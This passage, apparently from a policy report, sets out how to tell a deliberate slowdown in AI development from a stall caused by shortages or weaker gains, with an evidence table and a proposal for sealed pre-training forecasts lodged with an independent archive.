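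The record should name possible causes of a stall before one happens. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely but describes several ways it could happen. Larger training runs might bring smaller gains, and further progress might require a new basic design. Developers might run short of chips or electricity, or a sudden shock might cut the supply of either. Each would leave different evidence than a deliberate slowdown would.

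| Evidence | Sign of restraint | Sign of a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and electricity | Developers have enough but leave them idle or use them for other work | Shortages delay planned training |
| Small test runs | Results keep improving as forecast | Results fall short of forecasts |
| Sales and investment | Customers still want better models and investors would pay for them | Orders and funding fall before any restriction looks likely |
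| Company records | Managers withhold a useful model because of its risks | Managers drop a model because it is no better than the last one |
| Location | Work slows most where a restriction applies | Work slows everywhere, without a worldwide agreement |

No single sign is conclusive. For example, chips could sit idle because customers lost interest, so researchers would have to check sales before treating idle chips as evidence of restraint. The record should also include the dates of serious proposals and public commitments, such as the laboratories' endorsements in September 2026, in case investors reacted to those first.

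Those endorsements make an advance record more important, because a company that has promised to put safety before growth could claim that it delayed a disappointing model for safety. Before each large training run, companies could give an independent archive a sealed forecast stating the results they expect and the reasons they would stop. If a company ended a run early, researchers could open the forecast and compare it with the results up to that day.
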